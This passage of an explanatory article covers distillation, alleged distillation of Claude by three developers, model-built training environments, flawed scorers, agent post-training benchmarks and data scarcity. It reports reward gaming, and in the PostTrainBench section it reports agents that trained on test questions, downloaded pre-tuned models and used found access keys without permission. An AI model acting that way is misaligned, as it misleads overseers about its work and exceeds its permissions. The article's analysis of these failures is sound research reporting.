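With the mismatched teacher, the student's success rate on middle-length tasks in the domain where it practised fell from 13.0% to 6.1%, and the share of these tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 45.6% to 7.5%. The matching teacher had raised the success rate to 42.2%. The damage was mostly confined to that domain. In the other two, the mismatched teacher raised middle-length success rates from 9.7% to 27.0% and from 5.3% to 20.8%. The student apparently learned the teacher's general method of planning but lost its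 own recipes.

Performance rose early in training and then collapsed, which supports this reading. The teacher often penalised correct steps even more than incorrect ones, because it would not have taken the student's route. The tests used the student's original recipes, so a student that had fully switched to the teacher's recipes would also have failed. But the student's probabilities stopped moving closer to the teacher's before the switch was complete, which left it with neither set of recipes intact.

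Men and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning for new procedures and on-policy methods for general habits. Thinking Machines Lab similarly starts with examples of the new material, because a student model cannot practise something it has almost no chance of writing. For example, a company that wants an agent to follow its refund rules should probably train it on trajectories that use those rules before having a teacher model score its attempts.

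### Several teachers, one student

Developers can train a separate specialist for each kind of work and then merge the specialists' weights, as the *K2-Horizon* team did. Merging slightly lowered *Klear-AgentForge*'s scores, from 40.4% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 35.1% to 33.8% on another coding benchmark.

Multi-teacher distillation trains one student on its own attempts, which several teacher models score. According to Men and colleagues' account of the technical report for DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, its developers trained specialists in different domains and then distilled them into a single fine-tuned student. The developers of GLM-5, another 2026 model, used the method to recover skills that had weakened over several rounds of RL. The student was the model after the final round, and the teachers were earlier versions that still had those skills.

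In the crafting game, Men and colleagues trained three teachers, each perfect in its own domain and useless in the other two. A student then learned from one after another. In one set-up, the student's average success rate across all domains rose from 42.8% to 56.5% after the alchemy teacher and to 57.9% after the farming teacher, then fell to 53.6% after the electronics teacher. The alchemy teacher alone had raised the student's success on middle-length farming tasks from 34.9% to 52.6%, although it could not complete any farming task itself. It passed on a way of planning that worked in every domain, which left the later teachers little to add.

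The student needed all three teachers when it had learned a misleading habit in each domain. Its average score rose from 17.9% to 36.0%, 45.0% and 63.6% as it learned from each teacher in turn. No teacher averaged more than 33.3%, so the student ended up more broadly capable than any of them. This worked only because one style of planning was safe in every domain. When the researchers removed that style from the student's earlier training, learning from the last teacher cut its success on short alchemy tasks from 90.0% to 15.6%. Using all the teachers in the same stage might prevent some of this forgetting but takes more hardware.

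### The first teacher

A merged student can be broader than its specialist teachers, but someone still has to train those teachers. Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as mostly a search for strategies, and distillation as a shortcut once the search has found a good one. Suppose the search takes 100 units of compute and copying the result takes 2. Training ten more models with the same skill then takes 20 units instead of 1,000, but the first still takes 100. Distillation therefore saves compute for followers and for leading developers that want cheaper versions of their own models, but the developer of the best model has no better one to copy.

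The web agents show this limit. They never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks, a failure that Vattikonda and colleagues attribute to the teacher's limits or to rewards that were too rare. On familiar MiniWoB++ tasks, the student scored 4 points higher than its teacher, a difference within the margin of error, but only after RL had given it information that the teacher had not supplied.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the usual form of self-distillation, in which a copy of the student acts as the teacher after seeing a reference solution or feedback. This seems to avoid the need for a better model, but the new information comes from the solution or feedback, so the developer still needs a source for those.

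### Copying without permission

A developer without a strong model of its own to copy can try to copy a competitor's. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

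| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check the attributions because the statement does not include the underlying logs. It also includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

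The statement calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which leading developers apply to their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint is about whose model the companies copied and how they got access to it. The companies also allegedly used Claude for more than copying its answers, since its grades could serve as rewards in RL. Ordinary on-policy distillation would be harder, because it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the seller of a closed model can withhold.

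The alleged volume is large enough to matter for training. In *Klear-AgentForge*'s tests, an earlier Claude model averaged 67 turns per software issue. If every exchange were one such turn, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to about 190,000 attempts, three times the number of software examples that raised the small Qwen model's score to 38.2%. DeepSeek's 150,000 would amount to only about 2,200. These counts cannot establish Anthropic's claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, because they do not show which outputs the companies trained on or how well their models would have done without them.

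## Can AI systems build the practice tasks themselves?

The developer of the best model has no stronger one to copy, so its model has to learn new skills through practice, which requires environments. Writing them by hand is slow. Models now do much of this work, and agents trained in model-built environments have improved, in one case enough to match much larger models at machine-learning engineering. In most of these systems, however, people still supplied the original tasks or a reliable way to check the answers. Some valuable skills are also hard to practise in any simulator.

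### What a good environment needs

A training environment has to be realistic, contain tasks of suitable difficulty, and reward only the right behaviour. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of training an infrastructure engineer, which would have to build systems that keep running when a part fails, cope with more users, and resist attacks. A simulated company whose servers never fail could not teach an agent to handle failures, however many tasks it contained.

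Whoever writes the tasks, a person or a model, also has to match their difficulty to the ability of the model being trained and write harder ones as it improves. Tasks that the model always or never completes provide no training signal for GRPO.

The scorer is the hardest part to get right. If it checks only that a company's website loads, an agent can earn full reward by replacing the site with a blank page. Realistic tasks are harder to score because they have many acceptable solutions and many others that only look acceptable.

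### Why checking can be easier than solving

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a long series of trial divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 works. In the calendar example, an agent might need thirty steps to find and repair the bug, while a program can run the tests in seconds. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, developers can therefore have a model produce many mathematics problems, keep only those whose answers are confirmed correct, and train later models on them.

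A model that writes tasks also has the advantage of starting from the answer. It can multiply two primes and reveal only the product, or delete a working function from a program and ask the solver to restore it. The LongCat team picked a working chain of tool calls first, then wrote the user's request. A model can therefore write tasks that it could not reliably solve.

The advantage shrinks when there is no quick way to check the work. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a simple script cannot be used to score whether an AI would make an effective lawyer, since someone has to judge whether its arguments are sound and would win in court. Judging that takes much of the skill needed to write the arguments.

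### When the scorer is wrong

RL makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* gives a small example from RLVR, which is RL with rewards that a program can verify. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, correct formatting rose from 43.8% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

A scorer with a modest error rate can still seriously harm training on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and one in ten wrong solutions. If the agent is right half the time, 91% of the rewarded attempts are correct. If it is right only 5% of the time, this falls to 34%, and training mostly reinforces wrong solutions. This problem is especially likely on long tasks, because agents rarely succeed on them.

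Software tests have faults of this kind. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each SWE-bench issue has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original program and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that unrelated functions still work. The model doesn't see either set. A patch that passes both can still be clumsy or break something that no test covers.

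METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, would reject about half of the patches that pass these tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

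Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, damage elsewhere in the program and failure to fix the reported problem.

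METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on agents' ability. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review, and newer models may do better. The result suggests that training with a reward based only on such tests would reinforce many patches that a maintainer would send back. Besiroglu and colleagues made the same complaint about coding tools in 2025, and blamed rewards that code can earn just by passing simple tests.

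Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. In a small check by METR, maintainers found wrongly rejected patches on only 1 of 27 issues. Used as a reward, an overly strict test would train a model to guess the original developer's choices and would waste attempts that solved the problem another way.

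### Environments written by models

A model can write an environment's software as well as its tasks. Jiang and colleagues used 526 synthetic tool-use environments from *Agent World Model* (2026) for the RL stage of their *MidTool* experiments. Scores on the customer service tasks of τ²-Bench rose in all four before-and-after comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.8 points.

On BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe, though, the benefit depended on earlier training. Models with tool-use mid-training gained about 4 to 6 points from practice, while those without it gained less than 2 or lost a little. One reason may be that, as Jiang and colleagues note, the mid-training data already included records of agents working in the same synthetic environments. Much of the mid-training data also came from web pages, manuals and code, so people had supplied a good part of the knowledge that made the practice useful.

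The larger *Agent-World* collection relied on other models at almost every step. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, searched for material for the environments, wrote the tasks, code and scoring rules, and looked for the causes of an agent's failures. *Agent-World* reports that, before RL began, the agents learned from 40,000 trajectories generated by a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8. Such a system replaces human labour with the output of capable models, so it is partly distillation.

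*Absolute Zero* (2025) used neither a teacher nor a collection of human-written problems. A single web-trained model invented puzzles about short computer programs and then tried to solve them. In some puzzles, it proposed a program and an input, a Python interpreter ran the program to find the true output, and the model had to predict that output. In others, it had to work out the input from the output, or write a program that fitted several examples.

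The model also earned a reward for proposing useful puzzles. If s is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the proposer's reward is

R = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

and zero if the model always or never succeeds. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125. The rule favours the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve, and so produces a curriculum without anyone setting the difficulty. The resulting model did better on coding and mathematics overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected.

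The "zero" means that people supplied no practice problems. They did supply the web text behind the starting model, the three kinds of puzzle, the reward rule and the interpreter. The interpreter matters most, because it gives the right answer for any program that runs and finishes. Nothing equivalent exists for negotiating a refund or planning a research project.

### Practice in machine-learning engineering

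The clearest recent success is in machine-learning engineering, a field close to AI research that involves preparing data, training a predictive model and improving it through repeated experiments. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do this work. They built the tasks from old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset.

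Several agents shared the work of building the tasks. One agent chose suitable competitions from 11,649 listings, and another worked out how each competition's data was organised. A third wrote the scoring code and set aside data with hidden answers, and a validator then ran everything and sent errors back for repair. The agents produced 160 tasks. In a final review, people rejected only six because of problems with the answers or the scoring.

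Before any RL, the model learned from demonstrations, starting with general coding and tool-use trajectories and then moving to 636 trajectories generated by larger models. Those 636 covered machine-learning tasks from the new collection and an older one, as well as experiments drawn from scientific papers.

The RL method addresses the problem of giving one score to a very long attempt. A run could last 12 hours and 3,000 steps, and GRPO would normally wait for the end. Du and colleagues instead divided each run at every experiment the agent completed. All the decisions since the previous experiment received the same reward:

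| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions caused an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid result, below a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | +1.0 |
| Gold medal | +2.0 |

A valid result also earned 0.2 more reward if it was better than the previous one and 0.2 less if it was worse. This method gives the agent feedback many times in a run, so a good early decision can earn credit even if the agent makes mistakes later.

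On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions kept out of training, the starting model won a medal in 37.9% of attempts. General demonstrations raised this to 47.0%, machine-learning demonstrations to 62.1%, and RL to 72.7%, so demonstrations account for about 24 of the 35 points gained. Two much larger models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, also scored 72.7% in the same harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3%. When the researchers replaced their RL method with ordinary GRPO, the score fell to 56.1%, below the score from demonstrations alone. The percentages fit 66 attempts, which would make that drop four medals. It could be chance, but there is no evidence here that ordinary GRPO would have improved on demonstrations.

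Some of the skill carried over to other work. In one test, the agent had to improve the software around a small fixed model that solved competition mathematics problems. On problems the agent had not used while improving the software, the small model scored 43.7% with MLExpert's software and 23.3% with the starting model's. MLExpert also beat published scientific results on five of ten NatureBench tasks, while the starting model beat none. NatureBench is closer to the training, which included experiments built in a similar way from other papers.

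People contributed more to this result than the six rejected tasks suggest. They had set the competitions and collected and labelled the data. The reward scale also came from people, because human competitors' scores determined what counted as a medal. A research question that nobody has worked on has no such scale, so a developer would need another way to judge results.

### Agents that train other models

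PostTrainBench tests a skill even closer to self-improvement. An agent gets a pretrained model with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, one GPU and ten hours, and must raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. The agent picks the data and the training method itself. The rules allow no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. There are 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four models with seven benchmarks.

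In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported that small models trained by the best agent scored 23.2%. The same models score 7.5% with no extra training, and the versions their own developers trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reported 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% for a team of agents that all used GLM-5.2, which closes 72% of the gap. The earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable, because the organisers changed the benchmark during this period to make cheating harder.

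| Benchmark | No extra training | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
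| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | – | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents do best at function calls, where much of the score depends on following a fixed format that a program can check exactly. They are furthest behind the developers on open-ended requests and competition mathematics. Agents have the advantage of being able to specialise a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, while a developer's version has to work across all tasks. But the developers had far more than the agents' ten hours on one GPU.

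Published human research also helped the agents. *TrainExplorer* draws its ideas from a library of more than 300 papers. In a test with one small model, removing the planning stage that uses this library lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%. The system changes one part of the training process at a time so the agents can tell what caused an improvement. Allowing several changes at once lowered the score to 34.2%.

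Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Each method raises the benchmark score without the agent doing the work the test is meant to measure. Using the same score as a training reward would reinforce this cheating unless another check detected it.

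Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of work into practice tasks in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. Their agents searched recent conference papers and an evaluation platform for usable datasets, found 547 candidates and got 315 running. An automatic filter then compared a small model's score with a stronger model's on each task, and kept the task only if the scores differed by at least 10 points and were not both above 80% or both below 20%. After this filter and a check for unreliable scoring, 281 environments remained.

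Frontier models then attempted the tasks using written advice on avoiding common mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 324 of the best sessions. On PostTrainBench, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.1% to 29.9%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. The researchers had downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had chosen in published attempts. This made good data easier to find.

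When selecting sessions, Gao and colleagues discarded those in which the agent failed to improve the small model, which removed most of the difficult mathematics tasks. Their trained model was then weak on competition mathematics. A system that learns only from successful attempts can run short of examples in the areas where it most needs to improve.

Gao and colleagues say they have not closed the self-improvement loop. Their agent trains smaller models but has not trained a better successor to itself. People created the datasets and scoring methods, and stronger models provided the demonstrations.

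### What an environment is worth

Developers can afford to spend a lot on practice tasks. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a leading company could reasonably spend $1 billion a year on environments, about a twentieth of a $20 billion budget. That would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, which is roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time.

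Greenblatt compared this with the compute needed to train on each environment. If a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1, and a model makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a task, the compute costs between $10 and $1,000. Spending a similar amount on the environment itself could then be reasonable. Reuse strengthens the case. The full cost of one attempt is

c + E / (n · m)

where c is the compute per attempt, E the price of the environment, n the number of attempts in a training run, and m the number of runs that use it. With a $10,000 environment, 1,000 attempts and compute at $1 per attempt, each attempt costs $11 if the developer uses the environment once and $2 if it uses it in ten runs. An environment that the model soon masters is therefore much more expensive than it looks.

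Greenblatt nevertheless expected better environments to bring gradual gains. He argued that companies had already been improving their environments, so past progress reflected this. Spending more effort on environments would also take effort away from other projects that were nearly as useful. He saw no reason to expect a sudden jump, because AI systems would help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones almost alone. He guessed that AI systems might be about three years away from building good environments mostly on their own.

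Evidence from 2026 supports parts of this. According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, in line with his estimate. Agents can already convert hundreds of existing competitions and datasets into working tasks with little human correction, so in this respect construction has been automated faster than he guessed. But he was writing about new kinds of high-quality environment, whereas these competitions and datasets already provided the data and usually a way to score the results.

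The trained models improve a lot, but the gains mostly bring small models up to a level that larger ones had already reached. They do not show whether better environments have made the best models improve faster. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same frontier model, one on older environments and one on newer ones.

### Skills that are hard to repeat

A task can be easy to check but hard to practise. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each repair their own copy of a program, but they cannot practise buying things on Amazon's real website because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why agents have improved more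 slowly at using ordinary software than at coding, although he also mentions a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

Developers can build copies of popular websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can write accurate copies themselves. He sees no similar way for AI systems to practice starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. These can take months or years, and nobody can restart an election to see whether a different speech would have changed the result.

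GRPO cannot learn from an event that happens once, because it needs several attempts at the same task to compare. The RL method in *MLExpert* uses each reward directly, without comparing attempts, so it could in principle learn from a single one. But one lost election gives very little information about which of a thousand decisions was wrong, and current models need many examples to learn anything through training.

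Building more simulators also requires people who know the work. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading AI developers, including environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. The company needs experts in attacking AI systems to write the tasks, and McIntyre told Transformer that the supply of them is limited. He warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." Besiroglu and colleagues likewise call experts' unwritten knowledge the bottleneck, and want specialists to work on environments full-time for months. McIntyre's and Besiroglu's companies both sell environments, so they benefit if developers believe that good ones are scarce. Still, the successful automatic systems lend their claim some support, because those systems started from material in which experts had already defined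 the task and the measure of success.

### Learning on the job and in rehearsal

Patel mainly proposes letting models learn from the work they do for users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and that almost none of that work improves the models. Yet it shows what people need and which mistakes agents make in real organisations.

He suggests a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher, so it needs no separate scorer. Suppose an agent has spent a week in an accounts department and learned that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. The teacher is the model with the record of that week in its context, and the student is the same model without the record. After training, the student should check that supplier's invoices without needing the record.

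The method can only preserve what the agent correctly worked out during the week. Patel imagines that the user would approve or reject the work at the end, and that the model would learn only from approved weeks. The user then becomes the scorer and may make the mistakes scorers make, such as approving a neat report without noticing an error in it. The experiments by Ding and colleagues are another reason for caution, because tool use collapsed in some models that acted as their own teachers.

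Existing systems that learn from use work on a much narrower problem. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests the next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. It receives more than 400 million requests a day, all for the same kind of prediction. A single company's accounts department would provide far less data, and its work is much more varied.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of the work it has seen and practises in it. He cites EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner with the same playing time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. An agent could similarly spend one day with real customers and then practise with thousands of simulated ones.

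A program can learn the fixed rules of an Atari game from its screen, but people's reactions in a workplace are much harder to predict. Sceptics quoted by Transformer describe a circular problem in which models need real-world data to understand messy situations, but must already understand those situations to generate good data about them. An imperfect simulation can still be useful, and real results could help correct it. But if the simulated customers always accept the first explanation they hear, an agent will learn to stop after giving one, and the developer may discover the mistake only when real customers complain.

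## Is human-made data running out, and how much has progress depended on it?

The practice tasks that AI systems build still start from things people made, such as competitions, datasets and working code. Pretraining depends on people more directly, because most of its text comes from the web. The supply of such text is limited, and the leading developers may already have used most of it. But pretraining has not stalled, and OpenAI's models improved at predicting text much faster in 2026 than in the years before. Outsiders can only partly explain why.

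### What it means to run out

Training on a web page does not use it up. Data runs out in the sense that developers want more text each year than people add to the web. DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) found that, for a given amount of compute, a model predicts text best if it trains on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a run with D tokens takes

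C ≈ 6 · (D / 20) · D = 0.3 · D²

arithmetic operations. The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A developer that quadruples its compute every year wants twice as much text every year, and the stock of public text grows far more slowly than that.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training datasets to become as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about a twentieth of the central estimate. A developer who started from there and doubled its training data every year would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

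The leading companies probably started from a higher number. They seldom keep to the Chinchilla ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by this standard. By the formula above, a run at the Chinchilla ratio would need 300 trillion tokens at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. A run with 100 times as many tokens per parameter would need the same number of tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the compute.

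Patel and Han also compare a frontier model, in passing, to a container ship loaded with hundreds of trillions of tokens, about the size of Epoch AI's entire estimated stock. This figure is not a measurement, and some of those tokens would be repeated or synthetic, but it suggests that the early end of the 2024 forecast was reasonable. Leading developers do not publish how many distinct human-written tokens they use, so outsiders cannot tell which of them, if any, have reached the limit.

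### Stretching the text that exists

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed collection is to train on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. If a developer has U different tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, their fitted formula gives

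effective tokens = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where R* is about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, ten are worth 7.8 times as much, and forty are worth 15.2. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4. The first few repeats are almost as good as new text, and after a few dozen there is nearly nothing left to gain. Epoch AI's 300 trillion already includes an allowance for repetition, so a developer cannot multiply that figure by 16.

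Repetition also limits how selective a developer can be. A developer who keeps only the best 2% of the web has to start repeating text 50 times sooner than one who keeps all of it. Patel and Han note that training for dozens of passes on heavily filtered text gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Mohri and colleagues likewise found that, with enough training, their larger models did best when the training text was unfiltered.

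A second option is to have a model rewrite the text, so that each pass shows the same content in different words. Moonshot AI tested this on short factual questions while developing its model Kimi K2 (2025). After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly. Ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.4%, and a single pass over ten different rewritings gave 28.9%. Most of the improvement came from the first rewriting, so clearer wording may have helped more than variety.

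Rewriting text helps a model absorb facts the text already contains. It adds new facts only if the rewriting model supplies them. In that case, rewriting is partly distillation, which is less useful to the developer of the strongest model. That developer can still use its own model to make badly written pages clearer.

The third option is to pay people for new material. Epoch AI reports in a newsletter post on software progress that Surge AI alone had revenue of over $1 billion, but such sums buy little text. A developer that spent $1 billion on experts at $100 an hour, with each expert producing 1,000 tokens of finished text an hour, would get 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what *K2-Horizon* used in pretraining. No company would pay enough for experts to match the quantity of text on the web. Their work is worth buying only where a model learns much more from each token than from a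 token of web text, for example because the work records how someone found and repaired a mistake, which the web seldom shows.

### Better text or better training methods?

A data shortage would be more serious if progress has come mainly from better data rather than from better training methods. Patel and Han tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe (the network design, optimiser and other training settings) and a public web corpus. They then combined recipes and corpora from different years to train models, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

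The recipes ranged from GPT-2's, the earliest, to OLMo-2's, the latest. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest corpora, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole web and use classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model.

The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare how well the models predicted text, because each corpus would favour a different test text. They then asked how much more compute the 2019 combination would have needed to match the newer ones. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

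The gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the savings multiply, they combine to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data alone gives about 1.5-fold a year and recipes 1.24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data supplied about two-thirds of the total.

This is the only controlled comparison of its kind here, and the gap between 12.0 and 3.7 is large. But the comparison concerns very small models. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about two million times as much compute.

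Those 5.8 billion tokens would also fit inside OpenWebText, the smallest corpus. If the runs were near that ratio, the older corpus had enough text to train on without repetition, and the 12-fold saving came from better text rather than more of it. The experiment therefore shows the value of choosing text well when text is plentiful, but it does not test what happens when a developer has already used everything worth using.

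The results also depend on the tests used. Training on text that resembles easy questions about facts and common sense improves scores on them, and recent filters, like DCLM-Baseline's, often favour such text. The experiment included no agentic tasks, so a corpus that cut the compute needed to train a model for quiz questions by a factor of twelve might have done little for the model's ability to fix a bug. The experiment also made no deliberate use of synthetic data, developers' main hope for replacing the missing human text.

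Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable and reducing the memory they need. A test at a fixed small scale does not measure this benefit. They also expect better data to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing what they learned from good text.

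Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, claims that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which goes further than the experiment can support. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers have spent heavily on data and moved from uncurated web pages to processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, while model designs have changed much less. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, about 10-fold a year, would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, but it is hard to find a difference that large in their architectures.

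The argument is plausible, but heavy spending on data shows only that companies expect it to help. Epoch AI objects that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI's own 10-fold guess is also extremely uncertain, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If the true rate is near 2, there is no million-fold gain to explain, and the 1.9-fold a year from Patel and Han's experiment would already account for most of the progress.

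### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Fast progress might also have come from a few ideas that become more valuable as training runs grow, rather than from many new ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this. According to Epoch AI's account, it compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to predict text equally well at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶.

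These two figures imply that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. Extending that trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of about 14,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of over 20,000-fold at that scale, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and data that followed the Chinchilla study. The other improvements they examined added little at any scale.

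So a developer can appear to make rapid algorithmic progress by applying more compute to an old invention. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, with the LSTM runs stopping below 10¹⁷. A small error in the slope over that range would become a very large error by 10²³ operations.

The study does not show how much progress came from data, because it did not measure the gains from better data or post-training. It estimated an annual rate of 2.23-fold from the algorithms it examined. If overall progress was faster, the difference could come from better data, post-training, algorithms the study left out, or an error in the estimate of the overall rate. A better corpus might also help more at larger scales, as the Transformer did, but nobody has reported testing this across a wide range of compute.

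The two experiments do not contradict each other either. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to the Transformer. They also worked at a scale too small to show the full benefit of any recipe that improves with compute. For a frontier model, the 3.7-fold gain from recipes is probably too low, and the 12-fold gain from data may be too high, for the reason Patel and Han give. The gain from data could then be much less than 3.2 times the gain from recipes, or even smaller than the gain from recipes.

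Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. This favours better data as an explanation, because gains that depend on larger training runs cannot account for it. Better post-training could also explain the improvement, and much of the newer post-training data is the targeted material described in earlier sections.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

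Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the progress of pretraining from finished products, which also reflect RL and the developer's other work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) then reported measurements of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes that developers use the predictor's quality as a shared measure for safety limits.

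The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability p that it assigns to "chocolate". Doing the same for all n tokens of a text gives

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. At 60%, its loss would be 0.51.

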